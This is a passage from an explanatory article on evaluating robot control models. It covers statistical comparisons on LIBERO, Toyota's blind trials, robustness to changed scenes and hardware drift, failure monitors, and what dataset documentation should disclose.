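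Small samples also make it hard to tell whether one model is better than another. In *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a modified robot model averaged 91.5 per cent on the LIBERO benchmark and the original 87.9. The p-value was 0.295, meaning two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 30 per cent of the time.

A much smaller difference can be convincing when both models attempt the same large set of tests. *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compares a new model with π0.5 on 10,030 variations of LIBERO tasks. Both succeeded on 7,986, both failed on 899, only the new model succeeded on 661, and only π0.5 succeeded on 484. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to account for about half of the 1,145 variations where only one succeeded, and a split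 this uneven would occur by chance about twice in ten million comparisons. The new model is therefore almost certainly better on this test, but only by 1.8 percentage points.

### 1,800 blind trials

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute tested robot control models with unusual care. They pretrained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations of many tasks, fine-tuned it on individual tasks, and compared it with models trained from scratch on one task each. They ran 1,800 real-world trials, 50 for each combination of task, model and test condition.

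The operator running each trial didn't know which model was in control. The models ran in random order, and before each attempt the operator matched the objects to an overlaid picture of the intended starting position. Other people later rechecked about 27 per cent of the recordings and disagreed with the original success or failure label in 2.3 per cent of cases. That level of disagreement hardly matters for a robot that succeeds half the time, but it is higher than the failure rate of a robot that succeeds 99 per cent of the time.

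The fine-tuned models did better than those trained from scratch when results were averaged over tasks. But in simulation, with 200 attempts per task, they were clearly better on only three of 16 tasks in normal conditions and on ten of 16 when the researchers changed features such as lighting, textures and camera settings. The average also hid a serious failure. The fine-tuned model turned a cup upside down in 33.5 per cent of attempts, and in 89 of 200 attempts the robot never left its starting pose.

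Other simulated tests showed that demonstrations can cause hesitation. Some recordings began with the robot standing still because the operator was slow to start or the control interface was still loading. Models trained on these recordings had trouble starting to move. Removing the motionless frames helped the single-task models but, surprisingly, made the pretrained generalist more likely to carry out a task nobody had asked for.

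The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise. Its own tests are also uncertain, by about 14 percentage points either way for fifty attempts with a success rate near 50 per cent. That range applies to only one trained copy of each model, and training again on the same data could produce a better or worse one.

### What a success label leaves out

A success label records only what somebody chose to check. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot told to wash a cup, which can complete all the washing movements and leave the cup dirty. Simulated evaluations often check only the end of the episode. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), for example, scores LIBERO tasks by the final state of the simulator. An arm can knock over a bottle on the way and still pass if the bottle isn't part of the goal.

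Near misses are a particular problem because a habit that is safe for a skilled teacher may not be safe for its student. Suppose a teacher carries objects past a glass with an average clearance of 10 millimetres. If the clearance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 millimetres, the teacher hits the glass in about four of every 10,000 episodes, so a success filter would remove almost none of its data. A student that learns the same path but moves less precisely, with a standard deviation of 8 millimetres, hits the glass in about 11 per cent of episodes.

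The early releases in RLDG's bowl task were one such habit. The rough insertions in DiscoDemo's peg task were already harmful when the specialists made them, but they still counted as successes.

Finer measures can reveal some of these differences. The Toyota researchers divided each complex task into milestones, such as grasping the apple, and scored each attempt by the share completed. These scores showed a clear advantage for the fine-tuned models on four of five real-world tasks, while success rates showed one on only two. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a statistical method for comparing robots on such measures and stopping the trials as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

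Milestones measure a model's progress through a task but not how carefully it acts. To detect rough or risky behaviour, researchers also need to record quantities such as peak force, the smallest distance to obstacles, and damage.

### Changing the light, the layout or the wording

Many robot models score above 90 per cent on LIBERO, but its test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the scenes at a time and tested ten models. The table shows success rates in per cent for two of them and for two models from 2026. The newer figures come from *APT* (2026) and from *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested ABot-M0 without extra training for the changed scenes.

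| What changed | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT | APT | ABot-M0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.1 | 96.8 |
| Camera viewpoint | 15.8 | 59.7 | – | 65.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.6 | 37.2 | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 61.0 | 81.5 | 77.6 | 83.9 |
| Lighting | 79.6 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 94.9 |
| Background | 78.5 | 92.4 | 92.3 | 94.1 |
| Object layout | 70.4 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 79.1 |

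The four models score almost the same on the standard test, but their success rates range from 6.6 to 63.1 per cent when the arm starts in a different pose. Newer models perform well under different lighting, but their success rate still falls by about a third when the starting pose changes. The counts in the comparison of 10,030 tests give π0.5 a success rate of about 84 per cent across all the variations.

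A small drop in success rate can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT seemed to cope fairly well with reworded instructions, so Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all. On LIBERO's Object tasks, its success rate hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero. The robot tended to fetch the original object because the model had learned which movement went with which scene.

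Several models also kept working when extra objects appeared but failed when the target moved. Poor state coverage would explain this. If the target is always in nearly the same place in the recordings, a model can predict the recorded actions from that place alone.

*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) concludes that scores above 90 per cent on LIBERO largely reflect memorised training tasks. Newer models seem to have learned more than that, since a memorised movement would usually fail from a different starting pose, but they still have severe weaknesses. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* applies the LIBERO-PRO tests to π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7. On the longest tasks, success falls from about 90 per cent in the easiest condition to 9.4 per cent for one and 0.2 per cent for the other in the hardest.

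Targeted changes to the model or its training can help. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that raised a model's success on reworded instructions from 73.6 to 89.0 per cent. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a planner interprets the instruction before it reaches the part of the model that moves the arm. Rewording then did not reduce success, but a changed layout still lowered it by 21.3 points. A model's ability to handle one kind of change therefore gives little assurance that it can handle another.

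### When the robot itself changes

A working robot also changes over time, as people bump its cameras, its calibration drifts and its gripper pads wear down. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the tasks fixed and simulated 11 changes of this kind at five levels of severity. They tested nine models over 881,500 episodes. For the eight models tested on every group of tasks, average success fell from 93.2 per cent to 76.7 per cent at the middle level and 50.9 per cent at the highest. Moving the main camera reduced success the most.

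Two models with almost the same benchmark score could respond very differently to a change in conditions. Cosmos Policy succeeded in 97.3 per cent of ordinary episodes and π0.5 in 96.9 per cent. When the control loop ran faster or slower than in training, average success over the five levels fell to 41.9 per cent for Cosmos Policy and 84.6 per cent for π0.5.

A model can appear robust to an error because the test introduced that error into only part of the system. Adding errors to the arm position reported to the models had almost no effect, apparently because the models locate the arm by sight. But in that test, the arm's low-level controller still had the correct position. When Cui and colleagues gave the controller readings that were wrong by about 2 centimetres, OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks fell from 96 to 47 per cent.

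### Detecting failure while the robot works

Even if some failures are unavoidable, a monitor can stop the robot or call for help. Sentinel, a monitoring system described by Agia, looks for two kinds of failure and doesn't need recordings of failures for training. The tests include simulated robots closing a box and covering an object, and a real robot tucking in a chair.

Sentinel's first monitor checks for erratic behaviour. Many robot models carry out only part of each chunk of actions before predicting the next, so consecutive predictions overlap in time. If one prediction has the robot moving left at a given moment and the next has it moving right at that same moment, something is probably wrong. The monitor measures the statistical distance between the overlapping predictions and raises an alarm when that distance passes a threshold.

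This would miss a robot that consistently does the wrong thing, as JAT's arm probably did in Basketball. Sentinel therefore has a second monitor, a vision-language model that is used to assess from camera images whether the robot is making progress on the task.

The value of a failure monitor depends on how many false alarms it raises as well as how many failures it catches. Suppose a robot fails in 5 per cent of attempts. A monitor catches 90 per cent of these failures but also stops 5 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded. In 1,000 attempts, it catches 45 of the 50 failures and raises about 48 false alarms. Unnoticed failures fall from 50 to five, but more than half of the alarms are false, and people may start to ignore them.

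Neither monitor is designed to catch a bad habit learned from successful episodes. A robot that smoothly carries a cup too close to a glass behaves consistently and makes normal progress until it hits the glass. Detecting this habit requires measuring distance or force directly.

### Will more data and practice solve this?

There is good evidence that more varied data makes models more reliable. The Toyota team found that performance rose steadily with more pretraining data, and that pretraining helped most in unfamiliar conditions. In *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, Lin, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained 89 robot models on different combinations of data and tested them in 58,000 simulated and 2,835 real attempts. Adding images paired with text, or recordings from other types of robot, substantially improved how well the models coped with changed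 conditions, performed new tasks and followed instructions.

The kind of data matters more than the amount. Lin and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding robot actions compressed into discrete tokens, a popular technique. Cui and colleagues compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version trained further on LIBERO-Plus's changed scenes. The extra training raised success from 59.0 to 78.7 per cent when the camera moved, but did not help with faults that leave the images unchanged, such as a calibration error that rotates every movement.

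Changing the model's design helped with the calibration error, although extra data had not. Most of the other models output small movements, but X-VLA outputs target positions for the hand, and its success rate fell only from 97.6 to 96.8 per cent. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting its error, whereas errors in small movements can add up.

Learning from experience has also reduced failures. Practice and human corrections roughly halved π*0.6's failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. However, practice improves whatever the reward measures, so more practice can make a robot rougher if the reward counts only success and speed. This happened with DiscoDemo's specialists.

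More data and practice will probably keep reducing failures in the situations they cover, but they can't correct a fault that no sensor, label or reward records. Progress will also be harder to verify as models improve. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a robot succeeds at least 99.9 per cent of the time would take about 3,700 attempts without a failure. At a minute each, that is more than 60 hours for one task in one set of conditions.

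### What a dataset should disclose

Some dataset pages describe the teacher only with a label such as "expert", which isn't enough for users to judge it. They need the number of attempts and successes for each task and each type of starting position. In the earlier example of easy and hard starts, a page that listed only "1,100 successful episodes" would be accurate but not show the teacher's weakness on hard starts. The page should also define success, including whether the check covers the whole episode or only the end, and give any measurements of force, clearance and damage. Where rewards are available, publishing the full distribution of returns, as Gallouédec and colleagues do, makes an erratic teacher easy to spot.

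The documentation should describe every filter, including its threshold and how many episodes it removed for each task and type of starting position. This includes routine cleaning, since the Toyota team found that even removing motionless frames changed how its models behaved. Ideally the discarded episodes would stay available so that others could try a different filter or learn from the failures.

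Evaluation results should be shared just as openly. The Toyota team published its data files as *Data from: A careful examination of large behavior models for multitask dexterous manipulation* (2026), so other researchers can recalculate the results behind its figures.

A dataset's documentation should list everything the teacher could observe next to what the student receives, and explain how the teacher used any extra information. Saying that the BabyAI bot has "access to the full state" is too vague, because it leaves out the fact that the bot searches much as a student could.
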